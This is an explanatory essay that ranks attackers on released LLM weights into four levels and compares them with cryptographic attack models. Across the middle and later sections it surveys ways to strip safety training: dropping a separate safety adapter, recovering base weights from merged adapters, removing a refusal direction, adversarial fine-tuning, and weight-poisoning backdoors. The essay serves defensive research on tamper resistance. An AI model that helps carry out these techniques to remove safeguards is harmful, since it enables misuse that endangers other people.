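# Ranking attackers on released model weights by what they hold

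## Released weights, safety fine-tuning and how cryptographers rank attackers

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run or change the model, and some people will try to undo the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests.

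Attackers on released weights start with different resources. One might have a single adapter (a small file of changes to the model), another many adapters, and a third some example data. A fourth might be able to compute gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. Cryptographers have long sorted attackers on a cipher by what each one holds, and attackers on released weights can be sorted the same way.

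### What a release gives away

A developer can publish a model's weights, its training data, or its pipeline (the code and settings that turned the data into the weights). *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts current models by which of these are public. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Google's Gemma 4 come with weights only. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 and Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 come with all three. OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 come with none. Someone who downloads Llama 4 therefore has its weights but not its training data or pipeline.

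A company that serves a model over the internet can filter each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. It can also check who its customers are and watch for misuse. These safeguards work because every request passes through the company's computers. Someone who runs the model on their own computer chooses the program that loads the weights, and that program includes a filter only if they want one. A developer can ship a filter with the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that such filters can be valuable but are trivial for users to disable.

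A release is also permanent, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, by Casper and colleagues' count.

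Patches don't help much either. Zingg and colleagues point out that an ordinary software patch protects the person who installs it, but a patch that stops a model from helping with weapons protects other people, so someone who wants that help has no reason to install it. They conclude that a developer must test a model before release on the assumption that somebody will tamper with it. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

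### Teaching refusal and removing knowledge

The remaining protection is in the weights themselves, and most of it comes from safety fine-tuning. The developer first trains a base model on an enormous body of text, much of it unpleasant. The base model learns a great deal but does not reliably refuse any request. A second, much shorter round of training then teaches it to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, call these two steps the dominant paradigm in generative modeling.

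Training a model to refuse to explain how to make a weapon does not specifically remove the chemistry from its weights, so the model may still have that knowledge. Developers have two main ways to target the knowledge itself. "Unlearning" trains the finished model until it does badly on a hazardous subject. Data filtering keeps documents on the subject out of the first round of training, so that the model never learns it.

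In principle, an attacker whose target model refuses requests only has to change that behavior, while an attacker whose target model lacks the knowledge has to teach it the subject and needs material to teach it from.

According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo both safety fine-tuning and the best unlearning methods. A step is one round of small adjustments to the weights. This suggests that much unlearning leaves the knowledge in place but makes it harder to reach. Filtering the training data lasts longer, and some models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps, at least where the developers filtered out an entire field, such as the biology relevant to weapons.

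Filtering training data to change a tendency, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, has not been as durable as filtering out knowledge. One plausible reason is that a model doesn't have to learn a willingness to answer from particular documents, as it does facts. Filtering out knowledge also gives only limited protection. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that a model ignorant of biological threats could still answer questions about them if a user pasted in a textbook or paper containing the answer.

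### Adapters, separate and merged

A model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in every grid, and for a large model that is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method and, by Horwitz and colleagues' account, perhaps the most popular one of its kind. It leaves the original matrix W frozen and learns a correction to add to it:

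W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is a d×r matrix and A is an r×k matrix, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. "Low-rank" means that every row of BA is a weighted sum of the r rows of A. The correction BA can change every entry of W, but B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W.

If d = k = 4096 and r = 16, B (4096 × 16) and A (16 × 4096) each contain 65,536 numbers, or 131,072 in total. The full matrix W contains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers, 128 times as many. A model has many such matrices, and each one the developer adapts gets its own B and A. Together these pairs form the adapter, which is still a small file that is easy to store and share.

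The developer can keep the adapter as a separate file, in which case the software multiplies each input x by W and by BA and adds the results. Or the developer can add BA to W once and publish only the sum, which is called a merged adapter. Merging is attractive because the merged model is no larger or slower than the original.

If the safety fine-tuning sits in a separate adapter next to the base weights, an attacker can leave the adapter out and run the base model. If the developer has merged it, the attacker sees only W' and can't tell from that alone which W and BA were added. For example, with r = 1, let W have rows (5, 1) and (0, 2), and let BA have rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). The merged matrix has rows (8, 5) and (6, 10). But a W with rows (7, 4) and (4, 8), plus an adapter with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), gives the same sum, as do infinitely many other pairs. Horwitz and colleagues show that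 an attacker who holds several merged models made from the same base can often recover W from them, which they note people had thought impossible.

What an attacker can do depends heavily on what the attacker has, and a second or third file can matter more than cleverness. Cryptographers found that the same was true of ciphers and based their definitions of security on it.

### The four attack models

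To encrypt a message, the sender combines it with a secret key. The readable message is the plaintext and the scrambled result is the ciphertext, which the receiver decrypts with the same key. Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* lists four basic attacks in order of severity, and Douglas Stinson's *Cryptography* defines the same four by what the opponent possesses or has access to.

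| Attack | What the attacker holds | How it can come about |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext-only | One or more ciphertexts | Listening in on the line |
| Known-plaintext | Also some plaintexts with their ciphertexts, under the same key | Two parties open every exchange with the same greeting, or a company publishes earnings figures that it had earlier sent in cipher |
| Chosen-plaintext | Also the ciphertexts of any plaintexts the attacker picks | Temporary access to the encryption machinery |
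| Chosen-ciphertext | Also the plaintexts of any ciphertexts the attacker picks, other than the target | Temporary access to the decryption machinery, or a server that reacts visibly to whatever it decrypts |

In the first two attacks, the attacker only collects material. In the last two, the attacker asks questions and can base each one on the previous answer. "Severity" here means the attacker's power, and more severe attacks are generally harder to mount. A ciphertext-only attack, the least severe, requires only a tapped line.

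The Hill cipher, which Lester Hill published in 1929, shows how much an attacker can gain by moving one step up the list. To encrypt a message, the sender numbers the letters from a = 0 to z = 25, splits the message into blocks of m letters, multiplies each block by a secret m×m matrix K, and replaces each result with its remainder after division by 26. Simpler ciphers always replace a given letter with the same substitute, so a codebreaker can count letters and guess that the most common one stands for e. Counting letters this way doesn't work on the Hill cipher, because each letter of ciphertext depends on a whole block of the message. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, calls the Hill cipher harder to break from ciphertext alone, then shows that it is easy to break for an attacker who knows some plaintext.

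In his example m = 2, and the attacker knows that the word "friday" became PQCFKU. In numbers, the blocks (5, 17), (8, 3) and (0, 24) became (15, 16), (2, 5) and (10, 20). If X is the matrix whose rows are the first two plaintext blocks, and Y is the matrix whose rows are their ciphertexts, then Y = XK, so the key is K = X⁻¹Y.

The rest is school algebra with remainders after division by 26. The determinant of X is 5 × 3 − 17 × 8 = −121, which leaves remainder 9. Since 9 × 3 = 27 leaves remainder 1, dividing by 9 is the same as multiplying by 3. X⁻¹ therefore has rows (9, 1) and (2, 15), and K has rows (7, 19) and (8, 3). The third pair confirms K: (0, 24) times K is (192, 72), which reduces to (10, 20). Four known letters were enough to find the key, and the attacker can now read everything else sent under it.

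"Harder" is a loose word, and it means little when m = 2, because a computer can try all 157,248 usable keys. When m = 5, there are more than 10³⁴, far too many to try. The increase makes little difference to the known-plaintext attack, which needs five known blocks instead of two, plus a few more if X has no inverse.

Cryptographers can state exactly what a one-time pad ciphertext reveals, whereas for the Hill cipher they can rely only on experience. In the one-time pad, the message is a string of bits, the key is a random string of the same length, and the ciphertext has a 1 wherever the two differ. *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a chapter of the online textbook *Joy of Cryptography*, works through the message 01. The four possible keys are equally likely and produce the ciphertexts 01, 00, 11 and 10. Any other two-bit message would produce the same four ciphertexts with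 the same probabilities, so an eavesdropper who sees one ciphertext learns nothing about the message except its length.

An attacker who also knows the message can compute the key at once by comparing the message with the ciphertext. This does no harm unless the sender reuses the key, in which case the attacker can read the next message.

A cipher can also withstand one of the upper levels of attacker and fail against the next. *Chosen-Ciphertext Security for Encryption* (Cash, 2021) describes a scheme that picks a fresh random number r for each message, scrambles r with the secret key to make a pad, combines the pad with the message, and sends the result along with r in the open. If the scrambling is sound, the scheme is secure against an attacker who can have any message encrypted. But an attacker who can also request the decryption of anything except the target ciphertext can always tell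 whether the target hides message m₀ or message m₁, without learning the key. The attacker flips the bits of the target's padded message wherever m₀ has a 1 and submits the altered ciphertext for decryption. If the answer is all zeros, the hidden message was m₀, and otherwise it was m₁.

### What the order is good for

An attacker who holds more can always ignore the surplus. For example, someone who has access to a decryption service but doesn't use it is only a chosen-plaintext attacker. Cash sets the proof of this as an exercise. A cipher that withstands the strongest attacker therefore withstands the weaker ones too, so its designer needs only one proof and doesn't have to guess which kind of attacker it will face. A break that needs only ciphertext is the worst kind, because every attacker on the list can carry it out.

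This covers some situations that look artificial at first, such as a bank encrypting whatever a thief requests. But outsiders nearly always have some influence on what people send, and *Joy of Cryptography* explains that a guarantee that holds however the attacker picks the plaintext covers every milder case without anyone having to describe it. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* warns that a scheme built for the strongest attack may be less efficient, and that a weaker guarantee is the better choice where it suffices.

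The argument depends on two conditions, both of which matter when applying it to model weights. The first is that each attacker holds everything the attacker ranked below holds. Cryptographers defined their four attacker models so that this is true, but other rankings don't automatically meet the condition. For example, someone with a lot of computing power doesn't necessarily have a second adapter.

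Ranking attackers by what they hold also assumes that they all want the same thing. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) separated the attacker's goal from the attacker's means and worked out which kinds of security imply which others. They considered two goals. The first is to learn anything about the hidden message, and the second is to turn a ciphertext into a different one whose message is related to the original, for example larger by one. For a fixed goal, security against a stronger attack always implied security against a weaker one, but not the reverse. This ordering did not extend across goals. A scheme can prevent the second goal under a chosen-plaintext attack but fail to prevent the first under a limited form of chosen-ciphertext attack. Other schemes do the opposite, so neither guarantee implies the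 other. Attackers on released weights also have different goals. Some want to recover the exact base model, while others would settle for any model that answers harmful requests.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

All of this assumes that the attacker knows how the cipher works. The assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its method and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. Only the key has to stay secret. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives mostly practical reasons for this. A short key is easier to hide than a whole algorithm, which an insider can leak or an opponent can reconstruct, and a key is far easier to replace after a leak.

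Textbooks differ a little on how far the principle goes. *Joy of Cryptography* treats it as a test of whether a system would be secure even if its method were public, and says it creates no duty to publish. Katz and Lindell think the principle today also requires designs to be published, because experts find flaws in open designs and a design that has survived their scrutiny deserves more trust.

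A developer who releases weights is in a harder position than Kerckhoffs's general, who could lose the cipher machine and still keep the key. An ordinary open-weight release is a complete file that runs for anyone who has it, with no key to withhold. The developer may withhold the training data or the base weights underneath a merged adapter, and can try to keep secret how the safeguards work. By Kerckhoffs's standard, security should not depend on that last secret, so a safeguard should be tested against an attacker who knows the defense and designs the attack around it.

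## Four levels of attacker, ranked by what they hold

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of attackers on released weights that runs from one adapter, through many adapters and some data, to gradients. The ranking below combines threat models (descriptions of what an attacker has, knows and wants) that several research groups published separately.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published classification, which sorts attackers by access. Some slip bad examples into training data, some read and edit the weights directly, some publish a malicious adapter for other people to download, and some can only upload data to a company's fine-tuning service and watch the output. The paper doesn't rank these kinds of access, and ranking them would be hard, because someone who can edit weights may have no influence over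 anybody's training data. Someone who downloads a model and changes their own copy also doesn't need to stay hidden or make the damage last, whereas many of the paper's attackers want both because a victim will use the model and may change it further.

### What each attacker holds

Each level lists what the attacker uses to produce the altered model. An attacker who "doesn't run the model" doesn't need to run it for the attack, though anyone who succeeds will presumably run it afterwards.

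At level 1, the attacker holds a single adapter, either as a separate file or merged into one released model. They can read the numbers in the files and calculate with them. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a similar attacker, who downloads one published adapter with its settings and a public description of its task, but can't get its training data. That attacker wants to make a copy with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off, so the comparison with level 1 applies only to what the attacker holds.

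The level 2 attacker has many adapters, all made for the same base model. Horwitz and colleagues define this attacker as someone who has n merged models and assumes that they share a base, but who has never seen the base weights or the separate matrices B and A, has no data, and doesn't run any of the models. Their recovery method, Spectral DeTuning, needs only the merged models and the assumption that they share a base.

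A level 3 attacker also has some data and can run the model. The data might be a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The attacker runs the model on both sets and records its answers and its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. From these records, the attacker may be able to find a refusal direction, a direction in the activations that refusals partly depend on. The attacker can then remove it by editing the weights, without any training.

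Level 4 adds gradients. A gradient shows, for each weight, how much the model's error on an example would change if that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly uses gradients to adjust all the weights to reduce the error. In *AntiDote*, a method for training models to resist tampering, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal assume a level 4 attacker with full access to the weights and architecture and the means to retrain every weight.

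| Level | The attacker holds | The attacker lacks | What usually counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One adapter, separate or merged | A second model from the same base, data, results from running the model | Running the base model without the adapter, or estimating the base weights from one merged model |
| 2 | Many adapters of one base model | Data, results from running the model | Base weights correct to within a small error |
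| 3 | Also some data, and the model's answers and activations | Gradients | The model answers harmful requests, without any training |
| 4 | Also gradients | Only what the developer never published | The model answers harmful requests or regains removed knowledge, within a budget of training steps |

The word "also" makes the levels cumulative, as a valid order requires. Real attackers don't always fit these levels, since someone who can compute gradients may have no second adapter. Determining whether known attacks follow the order requires evidence beyond the definitions.

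None of the levels accounts for published training data or training code, either. Zingg and colleagues find that both can improve attacks, although they single out knowledge of the weights as especially useful.

### How far the match with cryptography goes

A merged adapter is a bit like a ciphertext. The attacker sees the sum W' = W + BA, where W is the message and BA is the pad that hides it, so level 1 corresponds to a ciphertext-only attack with one ciphertext. But unlike a one-time pad, which is random and as long as the message, BA is neither random nor large. When Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B to follow human preferences, the mean squared difference between merged and base weights was only about 10⁻¹⁰, so the "ciphertext" was numerically nearly identical to the message. If the adapter is a separate file next to the base weights, the attacker can read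 W directly.

Level 2 is closest to a related-key attack, in which the attacker sees one message encrypted under several unknown keys and knows how the keys are related. Here, every merged model contains the same W, and the attacker knows that each BA has low rank. The next closest match is a ciphertext-only attack with many ciphertexts. Known-plaintext attacks hold the same position as Level 2 in the cryptographic ranking, but they are a poor match because the Level 2 attacker doesn't know the base weights behind any of the merged models.

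At level 3, the attacker picks inputs and observes outputs, as in a chosen-plaintext attack, but can also inspect every intermediate number in the downloaded model, whereas an encryption machine's key stays hidden. Level 4 has no close counterpart. Chosen-ciphertext attacks hold the same top position in cryptography's ranking, but the attacker there queries a machine that stays the same, while a level 4 attacker can change the model by training it.

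A bigger problem for the analogy is that ordinary releases have no secret key. A cipher's user draws the key at random from a set of known size, so a designer can calculate how many keys an attacker would have to try, whereas BA comes from training. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, study schemes that publish weights in a disguised form. Their definitions allow for schemes with no key, and they criticize developers of weight release schemes for relying on informal arguments or experiments instead of reducing security to a well-studied hard problem. The same criticism applies to merged adapters, because the failure of known attacks to separate W from BA doesn't prove that the merge is secure.

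A codebreaker wants one particular message, while most attackers on weights want a model that behaves in a certain way. Many different sets of weights produce the same behavior. For example, a language model multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys (unrelated to secret keys). Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves every product, and therefore every answer, unchanged. It does change the gradients, so further training goes at a different speed.

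Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tried this rescaling on two models from Deep Ignorance, a project that filtered hazardous material out of one model's training data but not the other's. They trained both models on questions about hazardous biology. The unfiltered model took a median of 125 steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, and the filtered model took 150. When they multiplied the filtered model's queries by 8 and divided its keys by 8, it also took 125 steps. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction, by a factor of 24, slowed it to 225 steps.

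Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance seems too strong. The runs lasted only 293 steps, with three random seeds. On held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model still finished behind the original unfiltered one, at 54% against 60%, though that gap is uncertain with so few seeds. But the experiment does show that "can compute gradients" is an incomplete description of an attacker, because a single low-compute pass of arithmetic before training changed which model looked more resistant.

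For this reason, they define resistance relative to a stated family of attacks. An attack is a full training procedure, which specifies the weights to train, the method, the step size and the random sampling. Attack A needs τ(A) steps to bring the average error on the attacker's data below a threshold, and the model's resistance to the family is the smallest τ(A) of any attack in it. Adding an attack to the family can lower that number but never raise it. Similarly, each higher level of attacker enlarges the set of attacks a defense has to withstand.

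### Three goals

Attackers on released weights have at least three goals. A defense can stop one without stopping the others, as Bellare and colleagues found for encryption.

The first goal is to recover the exact weights of the base model. Horwitz and colleagues count an attack as successful if the sum of the distances between recovered and true weights, across all the fine-tuned layers, is less than a chosen ε. They contrast this with earlier attacks that aimed to restore the base model's capabilities by any method.

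Another goal is to remove refusals. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers after the attack. The rate is only meaningful if the model still works, because nonsense answers are useless to the attacker. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a defense against malicious fine-tuning, therefore assumes an attacker who wants to erode the model's safety training but keep the model useful for ordinary tasks.

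An attacker may also want to restore knowledge that the developer removed, or add knowledge that the model never had. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) separates this threat from the loss of refusals and general safety training, which most earlier defenses aimed to prevent. The newer question is whether somebody can teach a released model a forbidden skill using clean data that doesn't overlap with the developer's.

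Knowledge is harder to judge than refusal, because a model can appear to have lost an ability while keeping nearly everything it needs to use it. Rosati and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's last layer multiplies a set of features by a grid of weights and then adds a constant. Setting all those weights to zero makes the output the same constant for every input, so it reveals no knowledge. The features remain, though, and in one version of the example a single gradient step restores the ability. A test of what the released model reveals can therefore give a perfect result even when the model has almost no resistance to training.

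An attacker who achieves one of the three goals may also achieve another. Recovering the base model also removes the refusals. It restores the removed knowledge if the developer removed it after training the base model, but not if the developer filtered it out of the original training data. An attacker can remove refusals without recovering the base weights or adding any knowledge.

### Writing the ranking as a security game

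Cryptographers make definitions like these precise by writing them as games. A game specifies what the attacker receives, what the attacker must produce and how a referee decides who won. A system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power wins noticeably more often than some baseline.

Yang and colleagues write weight recovery like this:

1. The developer trains a model with weights W, and creates keys if the scheme uses any.
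2. The developer turns W into a release W'.
3. The attacker receives W' and any public key, and submits a guess W*.
4. The attacker wins if W* is within a set distance of W.

They also mention a stronger variant in which the attacker can request many releases of the same W. This is roughly the difference between levels 1 and 2, though in practice the many adapters often come from different people. For merged adapters, the winning distance must be smaller than the distance between W' and W. Otherwise the attacker could win by returning the release unchanged.

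Yang and colleagues call protection against this attack a weak guarantee, because recovering exact weights is hard and a scheme that prevents it may still allow attacks that don't need them. They found that one scheme, TaylorMLP, lacks even this protection. TaylorMLP uses no key. It publishes coefficients in place of some of the model's weights and makes the model slower to run. Each coefficient is a hidden weight multiplied by a known function of a second hidden number. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the weight and leaves an equation for the second number, and solving that gives the weight. In six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attack recovered at least 99.76% of the disguised weights to within 1%. It took under ten minutes per model on an ordinary processor, at a cost of at most 22 cents. TaylorMLP isn't an adapter, but this attacker had only what level 1 allows,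 which is one release, with no data and no training.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, wrote a more general game, in which a set called ATK lists the attacker's capabilities. It can contain four labels:

- see_model: the attacker can see the model that training produces.
- inject_learn: the attacker can change the training data.
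- inject_infer: the attacker can add material to what the model reads alongside a request.
- black_box: the attacker can send the model requests and read its answers.

In the game, the developer trains the model in several rounds, and the attacker sees or interferes with whatever ATK allows. The attacker then picks a request, the model answers it, and a rule φ decides whether the answer is acceptable. The attacker wins if it isn't. Since models sometimes give unacceptable answers without any attack, Villa and colleagues subtract a baseline. If the model gives acceptable answers with probability at least p when nobody interferes, the attacker's advantage is

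Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

If a model has p = 0.98 and an attacker wins 60% of the time, the attacker's advantage is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. The model is secure for a given ATK if no efficient attacker's advantage exceeds a small chosen number.

This is a good way to write down a ranking, but the game doesn't fit released weights. Villa and colleagues leave out attackers with a partial view of the model and have no label for adapters. More importantly, the referee always runs the developer's copy. An attacker with see_model can study the weights to write a cleverer request, but can't submit an altered model, which is the point of attacking an open-weight release.

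A version for released weights would let the attacker submit the altered model itself, with a different set of labels for each level:

- Level 1: {one adapter}
- Level 2: {one adapter, many adapters}
- Level 3: {one adapter, many adapters, data and running}
- Level 4: {one adapter, many adapters, data and running, gradients}

The referee would then apply the test for one of the three goals. With four levels and three goals, there are twelve possible security claims. Attackers at each level hold everything held at the level before, so a defense that achieves a goal against level 4 also achieves it against levels 1 to 3.

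Villa and colleagues also had to account for trivial wins. If an attacker trains a model to say that elephants can fly and then asks whether elephants can fly, the wrong answer shouldn't count as a win. The same applies to harmful fine-tuning, because a model that repeats a harmful answer from the attacker's own training data has given the attacker nothing new. The referee should therefore use requests that the attacker didn't train on.

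### An earlier ranking by data

Machine learning researchers have previously graded attackers by what they hold. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied an attacker who publishes weights instead of downloading them. A victim who fine-tunes the weights for a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, ends up with a backdoored model that calls a review positive whenever it contains a rare string such as "cf".

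The attacker has either the victim's fine-tuning data ("Full Data Knowledge") or only data for a similar task ("Domain Shift"). Kurita and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs to support testing the better-informed attacker.

The attacker with full data used a simple poisoning method to make the model call every negative review positive. With substitute reviews from the film site IMDb, the same method worked on only 14.5% of negative reviews, not far above the 4.2% that a model with no backdoor got wrong. But it worked on 100% with substitute reviews from Yelp or Amazon. A better method, designed to keep the victim's fine-tuning from undoing the poisoning, reached 99.8% even with the IMDb reviews. That method almost eliminated the advantage of holding the victim's data, and better techniques could do the same to any gap between the four levels.

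### Whoever has the weights can compute gradients

An obvious objection to the whole ranking is that anyone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model can compute gradients, using the weights, example text they write themselves and free standard software. Attackers at levels 1 to 3 are then level 4 attackers who haven't computed the gradients yet. The labels in Villa and colleagues' game have a similar redundancy, since black_box adds nothing to see_model when anyone who can see the final model can also run it.

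For ordinary releases, the objection is right about what attackers can do. Cryptographers also study attackers who look artificial, and Bellare and colleagues warn against taking such models "too literally", but those attackers are stronger than real ones, which errs on the safe side. Levels 1 to 3 describe attackers who are weaker than real ones, so a developer who tests a fully released model only against them learns little about how safe it is.

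The lower levels are more useful for grading attacks. An attack's level is the least that somebody needs to carry it out, and that affects which defenses could work. If an attack needs only a few merged models and some arithmetic, a defense that makes training slow or unstable won't stop it, because the attacker never trains anything. The defender has more ways to stop an attack that needs gradients and a specialist dataset.

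Levels 1 to 3 also cover people who lack computing power or skill. Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer has to store gradients and intermediate results as well as weights. But these limits restrict attackers less than they seem to, because fine-tuning is cheap and one skilled person can publish an altered model for everyone else to download.

The ranking makes most sense for releases that are only partly open. *Gradient Immunity* considers a model with mostly open weights, where the provider protects a small safety-critical set by freezing it, encrypting it or entangling it with the rest of the model. The attacker has full control over training, but only on the exposed weights. The paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true of encrypted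 weights, but freezing is a setting in the training software that the attacker can change.

*LoREnc* (2026) has a stricter arrangement for models that run on a user's own device. The attacker can copy the encrypted base weights and encrypted adapters, but the keys stay in protected hardware. The attacker tries to restore the model with Spectral DeTuning or limited fine-tuning, so the threat model includes a level 2 method and a restricted form of level 4. The stated aim is practical resistance to these methods, without a cryptographic proof.

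A developer can even publish all of a model's weights and still keep a secret. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes models with a public mode and a private mode, where a key lists which positions in the weights to swap to reach the private one. In the experiments, attackers with some of the private data but no key could fine-tune the public mode, but they recovered the remaining private facts no better than if they had started from a model that had never seen those facts. Other attackers had part of the key but no data, and the partial key didn't unlock a proportionate share of the private knowledge. Attackers could tell from the sizes of the weights which ones the key moved, but not where they belonged. All these attackers could compute as many gradients as they liked, but they lacked the full key, and none of the four levels includes a key.

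## An attacker with one adapter

What a level 1 attacker can do with one adapter depends on whether the developer merges the adapter and whether they publish the base model.

### The adapter is a separate file

An attacker who leaves out a separate safety adapter has the exact base model, with no calculation needed. Such an adapter can be tiny. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three open-weight reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. Rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as retraining every weight did, and preserved more of their ability in mathematics, science and coding. Without the adapters, the models reasoned well but were much less safe.

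"Base" here means the model the developer attached the adapter to. If that model already had some safety fine-tuning, it will still refuse some requests without the adapter.

### The adapter is merged and the base is public

If the developer publishes only the merged weights W', but the base weights W are available elsewhere, the attacker can subtract one from the other:

W' − W = BA

The attacker can turn the difference back into an adapter with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. The sum of the r strongest pieces is the closest rank-r matrix to the original. *PHLoRA* (2025) extracts adapters from fine-tuned models this way, using only the two sets of weights. If the developer used LoRA with rank r, the result is BA itself, apart from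 rounding.

The subtraction gains the attacker very little, because someone who wanted a model without the safety fine-tuning already had one. The difference is mostly useful as evidence of how the developer trained the model.

### The adapter is merged and the base is secret

The attacker now knows only that W' = W + M for some matrix M of rank at most r. As in the earlier two-by-two example, every such M gives a possible base, W' − M, so the attacker cannot recover W exactly without further assumptions.

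With d = k = 4096 and r = 16, not all of the 131,072 numbers in B and A count, because multiplying B by any invertible 16 × 16 matrix, and A by its inverse, leaves BA unchanged. That removes 16² = 256 degrees of freedom, so the number of values in M that can vary independently is

r(d + k − r) = 16 × 8,176 = 130,816

The attacker knows the 16,777,216 entries of W' but must solve for the same number of entries in W, plus 130,816 unknowns in M. Those extra unknowns equal only about 0.8% of the matrix's entries, but more computing power can't supply the missing information. Even with r = 1, the attacker is short by 8,191 numbers per matrix, and infinitely many base matrices still fit W'.

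The merged matrix and the base matrix W give identical outputs on every input that A sends to zero. These inputs form a space of at least 4,080 dimensions out of 4,096, so in one sense the attacker already knows nearly all of W, but the attacker doesn't know which inputs they are.

Knowing that M is small doesn't help either. The smallest possible M is zero, so an attacker who looks for the smallest correction will return the released model unchanged. Horwitz and colleagues point out that even the rank of M is hard to determine from a single merged matrix.

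This guarantee is still weaker than the one-time pad's, because some candidate bases may look much more like ordinary trained weights than others. An attacker who knew what untouched weights look like might be able to narrow down the candidates.

Some evidence suggests that adapters leave visible marks. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the strongest SVD directions of fine-tuned models with those of their base models. LoRA often added strong directions unlike any in the base model, which they call intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning almost never did. Weakening these dimensions made the models better at predicting text like their original training data, with little loss of performance on the new task. An attacker who could find them could presumably undo part of an adapter.

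The test for an intruder compares each direction with the base weights, which this attacker doesn't have. Many adapters also leave no intruders. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derives how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. Among the paper's rank-256 adapters, which were trained for mathematics and instruction following rather than refusal, the share of matrices with intruders ranged from 0% in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral.

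Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested a case closer to the attacker's. Their method normally detects new behaviors, such as backdoors, from the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. When they applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. So a single merged model can sometimes reveal something about its fine-tuning, but far less than would be needed to recover W.

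### Close to the base, but behaving differently

Being wrong about 0.8% of a matrix can matter, because even a very small difference in weights can change a model's answers a lot. When Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on example conversations, the mean squared difference from the base weights was only about 10⁻⁸·⁷. On a log scale of the distance from the base model's answers, where lower is closer, the fine-tuned model scored −0.99, while a model they recovered from twelve merged versions scored −9.32.

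The results were similar for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its fine-tuned versions had a mean squared difference from the base model of about 10⁻⁶·⁹, but their images scored 0.514 on a measure of visual difference from the base model's images. The recovered model's images scored 0.009.

An average over millions of entries doesn't show how well the small changes line up. Suppose each entry of a 4096 × 4096 matrix changes by 10⁻⁵, with a random sign. The changes mostly cancel, and for an input of length 1 the output moves by at most about 0.0013. If changes of the same size form a rank-one matrix instead, the output can move by 0.041, 32 times as far. Fine-tuning also fits the change to particular inputs, such as harmful requests, and changes many matrices at once, so the effects can build up from layer to layer.

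Xie and Alanwar tested whether the location of a change matters apart from its size. They scaled up a Mistral adapter in only the matrices where their theory predicted intruders, or in only the others, keeping the total size of the change equal. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled the predicted matrices and to 39 when they scaled the others. The contrast was far smaller in Qwen and Llama, at about 1.5 to 1. These experiments measured damage to general ability, not refusals, but they show that the numerical distance between two models is a poor guide to how differently they behave.

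### What a weight difference reveals

An attacker who has the adapter as a separate file, or who can subtract a public base, can study the update itself. So can a defender, such as a website that hosts other people's adapters and wants to detect harmful ones.

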